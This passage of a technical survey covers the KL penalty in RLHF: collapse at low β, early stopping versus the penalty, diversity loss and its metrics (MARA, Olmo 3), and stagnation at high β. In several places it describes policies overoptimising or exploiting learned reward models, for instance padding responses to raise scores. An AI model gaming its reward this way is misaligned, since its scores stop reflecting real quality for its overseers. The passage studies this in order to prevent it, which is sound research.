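A variance is never negative, so the optimal policy at β = 0.02 would earn at least as much reward as the optimal policy at β = 0.05. An inaccurate reward model cannot explain the lower reward at 0.02, because the formula describes the reward model's own score, whether or not that score is accurate. Training must therefore have broken down before the policy reached its optimum.

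The main suspected cause of the collapse is the critic, whose loss rose significantly either beforehand or at the same time. A plausible mechanism is that a weakly restrained policy changes faster than the critic can adapt, which makes the advantages unreliable. But the timing alone does not show that the critic failed first, since a failing policy would also make the critic's predictions less accurate and raise its loss.

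Lin and colleagues tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the critic, with no significant improvement. Restarting after a collapse worked better. They went back to the policy from three iterations earlier, gave it a newly initialised critic, and trained only the critic for one iteration before continuing. This led to a much higher reward, although the run usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations, which suggests that an outdated critic was only part of the problem.

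The threshold of 0.05 is specific to these runs. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT successfully at 0.02, with different models, reward scores and software. The stability of Lin and colleagues' runs also depended on other settings. Batches of 512 responses worked, but batches of 128 or 2,048 caused problems. LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model, sometimes reached a higher reward than full training because it did not collapse first.

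The reported rewards are the reward model's scores, so the results do not show that 0.05 gave the best responses either. A policy could already be overoptimised at 0.05 and collapse only at 0.04.

### The penalty compared with early stopping

If drift beyond the peak does the damage, stopping the run in time is a simple alternative to a KL penalty. In one set of experiments, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues compared several values of β and found that the penalty had no benefit beyond that of early stopping. For a given amount of drift, the true reward was the same at every β. A higher β made the true reward level off sooner, at a point that the unpenalised run also passed through.

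At the same drift, the penalised policies scored higher on the small reward model. The formula for π* explains this, because it gives the policy with the highest score for a given KL. But the extra score brought no measurable gain in true reward and only widened the gap between the two, which is why Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs.

They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to their hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how much the policy changes on each batch, which slows its drift from the starting model. In their runs, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not say why.

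The collapses at low β limit the finding, because early stopping can replace a penalty only if the unpenalised run reaches a good policy before it collapses. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, runs with β below 0.05 seem never to have reached a policy as good as the final one at 0.05, so stopping them early would not have matched it. However, the two studies measured different things, since Lin and colleagues report no independent true reward.

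As described earlier, resetting the reference model worked better than lowering β, which suggests that how drift is limited can affect quality too. That comparison matched reward-model scores rather than drift, so it does not directly refute Gao and colleagues.

Training can damage abilities that the reward model doesn't score. Lin and colleagues found that their model got worse at translation and reading comprehension as its reward rose. With PPO, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 partly prevented the loss. Averaging the model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning preserved more of these abilities for a given reward than the KL penalty did. Weight averaging also did better than early stopping in separate experiments, in which they repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its highest-scoring responses.

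### Whether a run needs the penalty at all

Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient β of 0.001. They wrote that the penalty probably had a very minor impact during most of training and might be wholly unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues cite this but report that a coefficient of 0.05 was critical to stability and let them train for longer. With it, the policy's responses improved significantly while its KL divergence from the supervised model stayed close to 0.

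Differences in the size of the penalty explain part of the disagreement. Bai and colleagues based their view on the KL divergence typically staying below 100 nats. At their β of 0.001, a drift of 100 nats reduces the reward by 0.1 points, which on the Bradley–Terry scale is the difference between even odds and a 52.5% chance of winning. At a β of 0.05, the same drift would reduce it by 5 points. A penalty of 0.001 could therefore do almost nothing while one of 0.05 does a great deal. This still doesn't explain why, with practically no penalty, one group's policies improved and the other's went wrong.

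Reward scale is unlikely to explain the difference in β. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 with the raw preference score, while the final recipe of Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 with rewards divided by their standard deviation, so the two values are in different units. But for the two penalties to be equally strong, the raw scores would need a standard deviation of only 0.02. A response two standard deviations better than another would then have a 51% chance of winning a comparison. Such a reward model would be nearly useless, so the penalty Bai and colleagues used really was much weaker.

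Run length probably explains more. Zheng and colleagues found constraints necessary for longer training, and their final recipe ran stably for 10,000 steps, or 1.28 million responses if each step used a new batch of 128. Bai and colleagues compared many of their policies after 200,000 responses, and in their later runs they halved the learning rate every 100,000 responses, which slows drift much as a penalty would. They also capped responses at 128 tokens, or 32 in some experiments. A cap that low prevents most of the padding that raised the scores of Zheng and colleagues' policies.

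The size of the reward model is another likely cause. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters and found the larger ones harder to exploit, while Zheng and colleagues used 7 billion parameters. This agrees with the smaller b that Gao and colleagues found for larger reward models, and with *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where only the larger reward model tolerated a low β.

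The effect of policy size is harder to judge. Bai and colleagues found smaller policies generally more difficult to stabilise and had to cut some runs short. They attribute this to the reward model's training data, which came almost entirely from 52-billion-parameter models, so a much smaller policy's text was unfamiliar to the reward model from the start. If they are right, a small policy might be no harder to train when the reward model has learned from comparisons of that policy's own responses. The unstable runs are also evidence against the view that the penalty was unnecessary at every size, though nobody reports whether a higher β would have stabilised them.

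The comparison data alone cannot explain the difference, because Lin and colleagues used Bai and colleagues' public data and still saw collapse at values of β well above 0.001. Their policy and PPO software differed from those of Bai and colleagues. Human ratings of InstructGPT were best at a β of 0.01 to 0.02, which is more direct evidence for a stronger penalty. The case for a penalty well above 0.001 is fairly strong for a long run with a learned reward model of moderate size. A short run against a very large reward model may need almost no penalty.

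## Mode collapse: how output diversity is lost

A run can avoid both reward overoptimisation and training collapse and still produce a policy that gives nearly the same response every time. Each response may be good, but the lack of variety is a problem when someone wants several story ideas, when a question has more than one reasonable answer, or when software samples many attempts at a problem and needs only one to succeed. Raising β may not help, even though it keeps the policy closer to a reference model whose output is usually more varied. Much of the variety can disappear before reinforcement learning starts, and in one controlled experiment a higher β reduced diversity further.

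### Measuring diversity

A model can lose variety in two ways. It may give similar responses each time it answers the same prompt, or it may write in the same manner whatever the prompt. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the two separately. Given a measure D that assigns a number to a set of texts, they computed

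$$D_{\text{per prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,K}\}\big), \qquad D_{\text{across prompts}} = D\big(\{y_{1,1},\,y_{2,1},\dots,y_{N,1}\}\big)$$

where y_{i,j} is the j-th response to prompt i. They used 500 prompts and 16 responses to each. A model that always repeats the same answer to a given question has no per-prompt diversity, but its diversity across prompts can still be high.

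Three common choices for D are:

- Distinct n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The measure counts the different n-grams in the set, usually for n from 1 to 5, and divides by the number expected in random text of the same length, because longer texts contain more of them.
- Embedding distance. A separate network turns each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses, and it is 0 when all the vectors coincide.
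- Effective number of modes, also known as the Vendi score. It uses the same similarities but estimates how many different kinds of response the set contains.

The Vendi score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities, divided by the number of responses. Eight copies each of two unrelated texts score 2. Fifteen copies of one text and a single copy of the other score 1.26.

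These measures can give conflicting results because they depend on different features of the text. The two sets of eight copies have an average embedding distance of 0.53. Sixteen responses that all differ moderately from one another can have the same average distance, but their Vendi score is 7.7.

Diversity metrics disagree more when one measures wording and another measures meaning. Karouzos and colleagues tracked the stories that a reasoning version of Olmo 3 wrote over the course of its training. The distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model used more varied phrasing to tell more similar stories, so counting only n-grams would have led the researchers to report a large gain in diversity.

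Token entropy, which most training software records, has a similar weakness. A policy can spread probability across many possible next words even when every likely continuation expresses the same idea. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from that of whole outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

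Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity between their instruction-following models. They suspect the diversity measures work better on short texts, and they note that reinforcement learning tends to lengthen responses, which distorts most of the scores.

### Why the optimal policy can be narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimal policy under the penalised objective is often not diverse, meaning that it does not give every high-reward response a high probability. In these cases, even a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would produce a narrow policy. Their argument is based on the ratio formula given earlier, in which β divides the reward gap between two responses.

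Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward one e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. At β = 0.001, the factor is 2.7 × 10⁴³. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that people would prefer the higher-reward response only 52.5% of the time. Errors in the reward model can easily be that large, so noise may determine which of two equally good answers the policy keeps producing.

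Most automatic checks give all correct answers the same reward. When two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model at every β. Lowering β therefore shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones but does not make a rare right answer more common relative to a frequent one. The same is true under the forward KL divergence that GRPO's penalty approximates.

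The title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* overstates this second result. Keeping the reference model's ratio preserves any existing imbalance among correct answers but does not reduce their variety. If the reference model is already narrow, the optimal policy is too.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and must be carefully tuned to do so. The two accounts are compatible. Without the penalty, any policy that always gives a top-scoring response is optimal, however few different responses it gives. The penalty selects one of these policies, or one close to it, according to the probabilities the reference model assigns to the responses.

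### Full support and practical collapse

Juneja and colleagues draw an almost opposite conclusion from the same formula for the optimal policy. They prove that if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, the optimal policy does too at any β above 0, because the exponential factor is never 0. They present this as a guarantee against mode collapse.

Both results are correct, but they rest on different definitions of collapse. Juneja and colleagues' theorem rules out a probability of exactly 0, while GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether good responses are likely enough to appear in samples. A response with a probability of 1 in 22,000 is consistent with the theorem, but the chance of seeing it in 16 samples is about 0.07%. At β = 0.001 and the same reward gap, it would practically never appear.

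Text-generation software often removes even the small chance of a rare response. A common setting, top-p sampling at 0.95, keeps the most likely next tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest. A rare response that needs a discarded token then has a probability of 0.

Juneja and colleagues also give an identity that shows how the KL penalty differs from a plain entropy bonus:

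$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The first term favours a spread-out policy, and the second favours responses that the reference model considers likely. An extra entropy bonus changes the balance between them. For a bonus with weight α, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\alpha)}\; e^{\,r(y)/(\beta+\alpha)}$$

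With α equal to β, the exponent on the reference probability is one half, so two equally rewarded answers whose reference probabilities have a ratio of 9 to 1 end up at 3 to 1. The bonus can therefore narrow the gap between equally rewarded answers, which β alone cannot do. However, it flattens the distribution over bad responses as well as good ones, and differences in reward still have an exponential effect on the probabilities.

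### How training can narrow a policy beyond the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the correct format, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most collapsed to 1, which the starting model was already more likely to write.

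The formula for the optimum does not fully explain this. It predicts that a policy keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A policy that stops producing one of them has therefore gone too far, unless the starting model hardly ever produced it. Any run that settled on 2 moved in the wrong direction.

A simplified policy with one logit for each complete response shows how training can overshoot. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of the expected reward J with respect to a response's logit is

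$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Suppose the policy gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The expected reward is 0.5, so the update raises the first answer's logit by 0.2 and the second's by only 0.05. Both answers earn the same reward, but the common one gains faster because the policy samples it more often. The ratio of their probabilities starts at 4 to 1 and grows as long as the policy still makes mistakes.

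A KL penalty opposes mode collapse, though weakly when β is small. Sampling can also remove its effect. If a policy gives the same answer eight times in a group of eight, every response has the same reward and the same penalty. In GRPO or RLOO with the penalty in the reward, all eight advantages are then 0, so the group provides no gradient to restore other answers.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* describes the same pattern in GRPO runs on reasoning tasks, where the policy finds one solution, concentrates on it and stops exploring alternatives. The paper attributes this to the mode-seeking behaviour of the usual reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*). GX-Chen and colleagues, as described earlier, reject that as a general explanation. In their own experiment, the runs ended narrower than the target, which suggests that the path of training matters as well as the target.

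### Rescaling rewards to keep several good answers

If the target is the problem, a different reward can define a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which aims to give every sufficiently good response the same optimal probability. It chooses a threshold τ, and among the sampled responses that reach it, takes the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, z. It then replaces each reward with

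$$\bar r(y) = \begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y) < \tau \\[4pt] r(z) + \beta\,\log\dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} & \text{if } r(y) \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

The added term compensates for a low reference probability. Suppose two correct answers each earn a reward of 1, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. At β = 0.01, the rarer answer receives a bonus of 0.01 × log 9, or about 0.022. In the formula for the optimum, this bonus becomes a factor of 9, which exactly cancels the 9-to-1 ratio between the reference probabilities.

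MARA also has drawbacks. It gives every response that reaches the threshold τ the same probability under the optimal policy, whether the response is barely good enough or excellent. Its bonus is also proportional to β, so it disappears in runs without a KL penalty.

In the two-number task, many MARA runs learned to produce 1 and 2 almost equally often, and their outputs were correct about as often as those of ordinary runs. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward model and evaluated it on a separate set of open-ended questions. A second reward model, not used in training, scored its answers.

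| Model | Training reward | Independent reward | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

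MARA scored slightly lower than RLOO on the training reward but higher on an independent reward. Its effect on diversity depends on the measure. It increased distinct n-grams but did not improve embedding distance. The number of functionally different answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14 with the usual penalty, but this gain of 0.26 is smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 0.34). With the forward penalty, the number rose to 4.62, a gain of about twice the standard error.

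The result may be mixed because MARA treats two wordings of the same idea as different responses. Spreading probability over wordings raises the n-gram score without adding ideas. This is less likely with numbers and molecules. In drug design, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to an existing method for generating molecules and found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules on average, across two tasks and two quality thresholds. But the number of broadly different molecular structures changed little, and on one task it fell from 67 to 59 at the lower threshold.

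Other methods change the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, which cancels the advantage that common answers get from being sampled often. The policy then tends to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and the KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a target distribution from each group of sampled responses and trains the policy towards it with an approximation of the forward divergence.

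*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the reverse KL divergence as a way to preserve diversity. However, the analysis of GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that switching to a forward KL penalty would not by itself promote a rare correct answer, because the optimum under either penalty keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers.

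### What happened when researchers varied β

Kirk and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it with PPO at a β of 0.05, so the supervised model and the PPO policy differed only in the last stage of training. As a third method, they sampled 16 summaries of each post from the supervised model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

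Per-prompt diversity was much lower after reinforcement learning, in distinct n-grams and in embedding distance. Diversity across prompts dropped much less. A measure of logical diversity, based on how often responses contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. The results were similar for OPT, another family of open models, at several sizes.

Picking the best of 16 summaries did not reduce diversity across prompts, although it used the same reward model. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the loss of diversity and that the kind of optimisation matters. The amount of optimisation probably matters too, because picking the best of 16 responses moves the output at most about 1.8 nats from the supervised model, and PPO usually moves it much further.

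They then varied β to see whether a stronger penalty would trade some performance for diversity. Performance generally fell as β rose, as they expected, but per-prompt diversity fell too. They do not explain the result.

The formula for the optimum allows this over part of its range. In the earlier three-response example, the reference model assigned the responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the least likely response scored highest.

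| Policy | Entropy, in nats |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.80 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.85 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 1.09 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.001 |

Lowering β from 10 to 1 increases the entropy, because it moves probability from a dominant response to rarer ones. Raising β can therefore reduce diversity when the reference model assigns a high probability to a low-scoring response. When β falls below 1, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response.

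This is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Kirk and colleagues' result. Their supervised model was more diverse than the trained policy, and a policy at its optimum must approach the supervised model as β grows, so a stronger penalty would eventually have to restore the lost diversity. Either the values they tried were too low to show the recovery, or their runs ended some way from the optimum. The experiment covered one task and one main model, so it does not show that a higher β usually reduces diversity, but it is a good reason not to assume that a higher β increases diversity without measuring it.

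### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Kirk and colleagues attributed the loss of diversity to reinforcement learning, but in some recent models most of it happens earlier. Karouzos and colleagues evaluated 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks that included summarisation, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. Two of the three training lineages, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think learns to reason at length before answering, while Instruct answers directly.

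The table shows the change at each stage in points, where 100 is the embedding distance of the pretrained model, averaged over the tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

In both lineages, supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity than any other stage. Think trained on about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute its larger loss to this narrow range of sources. Instruct drew on a wider range and kept more diversity until DPO. The effective number of modes fell from about 3.4 in the pretrained model to about 1.8 at the end of both lineages.

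The two lineages are not independent, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 points. Instruct's −38 is therefore the net effect of an initial collapse and a partial recovery. In the median case, the second round of fine-tuning restored 40% of the diversity lost in the first. Both rounds used the same method, which supports the view that the data matters. Because Instruct did not start from a fresh pretrained model, we don't know how much diversity its data would have removed from one.

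The small changes in diversity during reinforcement learning are weak evidence about classic RLHF. Olmo 3 was trained in this stage with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so it had no learned reward model to exploit and no β to vary. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the absence of a penalty let Think recover some kinds of response that earlier stages had suppressed. The third lineage, RL-Zero, which skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO, kept 93% of the pretrained model's diversity on average.

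An average over 15 tasks can hide large losses on the tasks the reward covers. In the Instruct lineage, reinforcement learning reduced diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 37% of the pretrained model's level. The RL-Zero models trained on code kept 88% of their diversity, compared with 99% for those trained to follow instructions. A test that accepts only working programs probably leaves fewer acceptable responses than a format check.

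Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the Think models' uniform answers. They made the models answer directly by inserting an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on a set of geometry problems. Answer diversity still did not recover, so the narrowing was in the models' weights.

### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

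A fall in diversity can be an improvement. Suppose a pretrained model answers the same question 16 times, giving eight identical correct answers and eight different wrong ones, and after training it gives the correct answer all 16 times. Its diversity has fallen to 0 only because it has stopped giving wrong answers.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance over all 16 responses and then over only the correct ones, using the six tasks with answers that software can check. If the drop is just as large among the correct responses, training has made them more alike, whereas if it disappears, the lost variety came from mistakes.

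| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct responses |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The claim that alignment merely removes bad answers is therefore close to the truth for HumanEval and mostly wrong for IFEval. The claim can't be checked this way for stories and contested questions. A language-model judge preferred stories from both Think and Instruct to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but their effective number of story types fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. This training therefore helps readers of a single story but makes it harder to get many different ones.

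Narrowing among correct answers also makes repeated sampling less useful. Karouzos and colleagues compared an RL-Zero model to the Think model without its reasoning. Each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on one attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. *The Choice of Divergence* describes a related pattern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where accuracy on a single attempt improves but the chance of solving a problem in several attempts often falls.

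### Majority opinion and familiar text in preference data

Preference data can narrow a policy even when raters do their job well. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a formal reply and 40% prefer a casual one. A reward model trained on their pooled comparisons learns to score the formal reply higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the two replies are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy at β = 1 reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it makes the formal reply about 640 million times as likely as the casual one. Karouzos and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) for a similar result, that training on a single reward can amplify majority preferences until they dominate almost completely.

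Raters may also favour text that sounds familiar, because it is easier to read and to judge. Such a typicality bias would reward responses that the reference model already finds likely. If the reward is the true quality q plus a small multiple a of the reference model's log-probability, the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+a/\beta}\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

If two responses are equally good but one is ten times as likely under the reference model, then with a = 0.02 the more likely one scores 0.046 points higher and wins 51% of comparisons. Few people would notice such a small bias in the labels. But at β = 0.02 the exponent is 2, so the probability ratio between the two responses grows from 10:1 to 100:1, and at β = 0.01 it grows to 1,000:1.

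When the reward has a typicality bias, lowering β makes the more familiar of two equally good responses increasingly dominant, whereas the optimal policy under an unbiased reward keeps their ratio the same at every β. The size of this effect in practice depends on a, which may vary with the raters, their instructions and the task.

### How much of the loss β can control

β has the most influence over losses that come from reward gaps, including those that come from divided or biased raters. A larger β shrinks the exponential effect of each gap, at the cost of a lower reward. It has no influence over the optimal ratio between equally rewarded answers, and it cannot restore variety that the reference model has already lost. In that last case a strong penalty may even do harm, by holding the policy close to a narrow reference.

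The Olmo 3 results roughly indicate how much of the loss β and a KL penalty could prevent. The losses across all stages total 66 points in both the Think and Instruct lineages. Supervised fine-tuning, which has no β, accounts for 62 of them in Think and 38 in Instruct. DPO, which has a β because it fits the same penalised objective, accounts for 4 and 23 respectively. Even if a different β had prevented all the loss in DPO, and a KL penalty all the loss in reinforcement learning, the total loss would have been about 6% smaller in Think and 42% smaller in Instruct.

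These are generous upper limits for two related lineages, and the share could be higher in others. Kirk and colleagues started with a supervised model trained on human-written summaries, which lost much of its variety during reinforcement learning. There was more variety to preserve in that case, but raising β did not help. Broader fine-tuning data and rewards that do not favour one good answer over another address causes of diversity loss that changing β cannot.

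## A penalty that is too strong: stagnation, and runs without a penalty

When β is too high, the policy stays close to the reference model and its reward levels off, although it could still learn to produce better responses. The text stays fluent and entropy holds steady, so the run can look as if it has finished learning. Other faults also flatten the reward curve, and lowering β does not fix them. Many recent recipes for mathematics, code and tool use avoid the stagnation caused by a high β by leaving out the KL penalty.

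### Where a strong penalty stops the policy

Training raises the probability of a response as long as its reward, minus its penalty, is above the average for the prompt. But the penalty on a response grows as the response becomes more likely. For a simplified policy with one logit θ_i for each complete response, the gradient of the penalised objective J is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\left[\,r_i - \beta \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}} - J\right]$$

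Suppose a good response scores 1, all others score 0, and the reference model gives the good response a probability of 0.1. With β = 1, the good response's advantage (its reward after the KL penalty, minus the policy's average) starts at 0.9. When its probability reaches 0.2, the penalty subtracts 0.69 from its reward and the advantage falls to 0.15. At a probability of about 0.23 the advantage is 0 and learning stops, though the policy still fails more than three-quarters of the time.

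At the optimal policy, reward rises by β points per additional nat of drift. If the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution, the earlier approximations for gain and drift are exact. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the optimal policy gains 2 points and drifts 2 nats at β = 0.5. At β = 2, it gains half a point and drifts an eighth of a nat.

How much a given β limits the reward also depends on how good the reference model is. The table applies the earlier formula for a reward of 0 or 1.

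| Reference model's success rate | Optimum at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A β of 0.2 barely limits improvement on questions that the reference model gets right half the time, but it prevents most of the possible improvement on questions that the model almost never solves. The same β applies to both kinds of question in a run.

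### Raising β in the InstructGPT runs

Ouyang and colleagues found that their first RLHF policies had become worse at public benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP. A stronger penalty for moving away from the pretrained model seemed a natural remedy. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies at a range of β values up to 2.0, 100 times their default, and used the pretrained GPT-3 model as the reference instead of the supervised one.

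Even a β of 2.0 did not restore the benchmark scores, and reward on held-out prompts fell significantly. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates worked better. With enough weight on that text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model recovered its benchmark performance but lost some reward. A single weight worked well for every model size up to 175 billion parameters.

The penalty probably failed because it measures drift only on responses to the training prompts. Those prompts were mostly instructions from users, so a policy could stay close to GPT-3 on them and still change its behaviour on a reading-comprehension test. The pretraining text covers a much wider range than the prompts. A higher β gave partial protection in the runs of Lin and colleagues, but it works indirectly.

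Some of the lost reward may come from the choice of reference model. The policies started from a supervised model, but the penalty was measured against plain GPT-3, so a strong penalty pulled them back towards a model with no instruction training. With the supervised model as the reference, the same β would hold the policy at its starting quality instead of pushing it lower.

### A plateau at a very small β

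A β of 2 is extreme, but Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) report stagnation at 0.001 in *Kevin*. They used GRPO on 180 tasks to train QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write CUDA kernels, which are low-level programs that run on graphics processors. The policy had four attempts at each task, with feedback on errors and speed after each one. A correct kernel earned a reward of 0.3 plus its speed relative to the standard PyTorch version, and an incorrect one earned 0.

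The reward climbed steadily with the KL coefficient β at 0 but plateaued with β at 0.001. The recipe without the penalty raised the share of test tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%.

Baronio and colleagues had added the penalty because longer runs degenerated into repetitive nonsense, which appeared first in the final attempt and then spread to the earlier ones. The first sign was in the openings of the model's reasoning. QwQ-32B always begins with "Okay,", but after 40 steps it began to produce openings such as "Okay Amigos". These became more common from about step 48, some 15 steps before the nonsense appeared. Penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 both slowed learning without making the runs more stable. A tight limit on gradient size, together with dividing the loss by a constant instead of by each response's length, delayed the nonsense until step 100.

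The formula for the optimal policy cannot explain the plateau. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 1 point would let the odds between two responses change by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the policy must have stalled far short of its optimum. The way GRPO applies the penalty may be part of the reason. With k3 in the loss, the penalty pushes up the log-probability of a sampled token with a strength of β(ρ − 1), where ρ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gave it 0.001. The push on that token is about 0.5 even at this β, which is comparable to a typical advantage in GRPO. Such tokens are rare, but responses in these runs could be 16,000 tokens long or more, so a response may still contain some.

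The result could also be due to chance. Each run took several days, and Baronio and colleagues say that limited computing power kept them from more exhaustive comparisons. Their result is a good reason to test a run without the penalty when the reward is verifiable, but it is weak evidence that a KL coefficient of 0.001 is too high in general.

### Capable and weak starting models

Published results differ on whether a KL penalty helps or hurts. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, attribute this to the quality of the starting model. They treat planning as finding a path through a network of nodes. For example, each node could represent one arrangement of a set of blocks, and each link a legal move. The model receives a start and a target and writes the nodes in between. A valid path earns a reward of 1, and anything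 else earns 0.

They prove that when training with a KL penalty settles, the probability q(k) of moving to node k is either 0 or satisfies

$$q(k) \;\propto\; q_{\mathrm{base}}(k)\; e^{\,p(k)/\beta}$$

where q_base(k) is the starting model's probability for that move and p(k) is the chance that a path through k turns out valid. (They write λ for β.) This is the formula for the optimal policy applied to a single step, with the chance of success in place of the reward.

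The penalty keeps a valid move in use if the starting model gives it a reasonable probability, and keeps it rare if the starting model gives it very little. The case q(k) = 0 is also a resting point, because a policy that never samples a move receives no signal to bring it back, even from the penalty.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a transformer with one layer and one attention head, using a random graph of 100 nodes. Without a penalty, the policy reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs. The variety of its paths kept shrinking afterwards, until it wrote only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. With a penalty, it kept many different correct paths but never reached full training accuracy. A larger β preserved more variety and lowered training accuracy further. On new pairs, the penalty limited both overfitting and the possible gain in accuracy.

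The experiment is better evidence for the trade-off between accuracy and variety than for the claim that a penalty holds back a weak base model. That claim rests on the formula, because all the policies in the main comparison started from the same base model. The proof also assumes that the model's next step depends only on the current node and the target, which is reasonable for this task but not for ordinary text. The result on variety contrasts with Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, where a higher β made responses less varied.

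### Other causes of a flat reward curve

Dropping the penalty doesn't guarantee progress. Baronio and colleagues first trained their model on single attempts at each task with β at 0, and the reward levelled off after about 50 steps. Many kernels were one small error away from working but earned 0, the same as kernels that were far from working. Among the correct kernels, the policy favoured safe solutions over fast ones. Giving the model several attempts per task, so that it could correct its mistakes, solved the problem. Clipping that is too tight can also stall a run, and so can two conditions that are easy to mistake for a high β.

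#### Exhausted entropy

A policy that has become nearly certain of every token samples almost the same response each time, and PPO cannot reinforce a better response that never appears. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance in runs without any control on entropy followed a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

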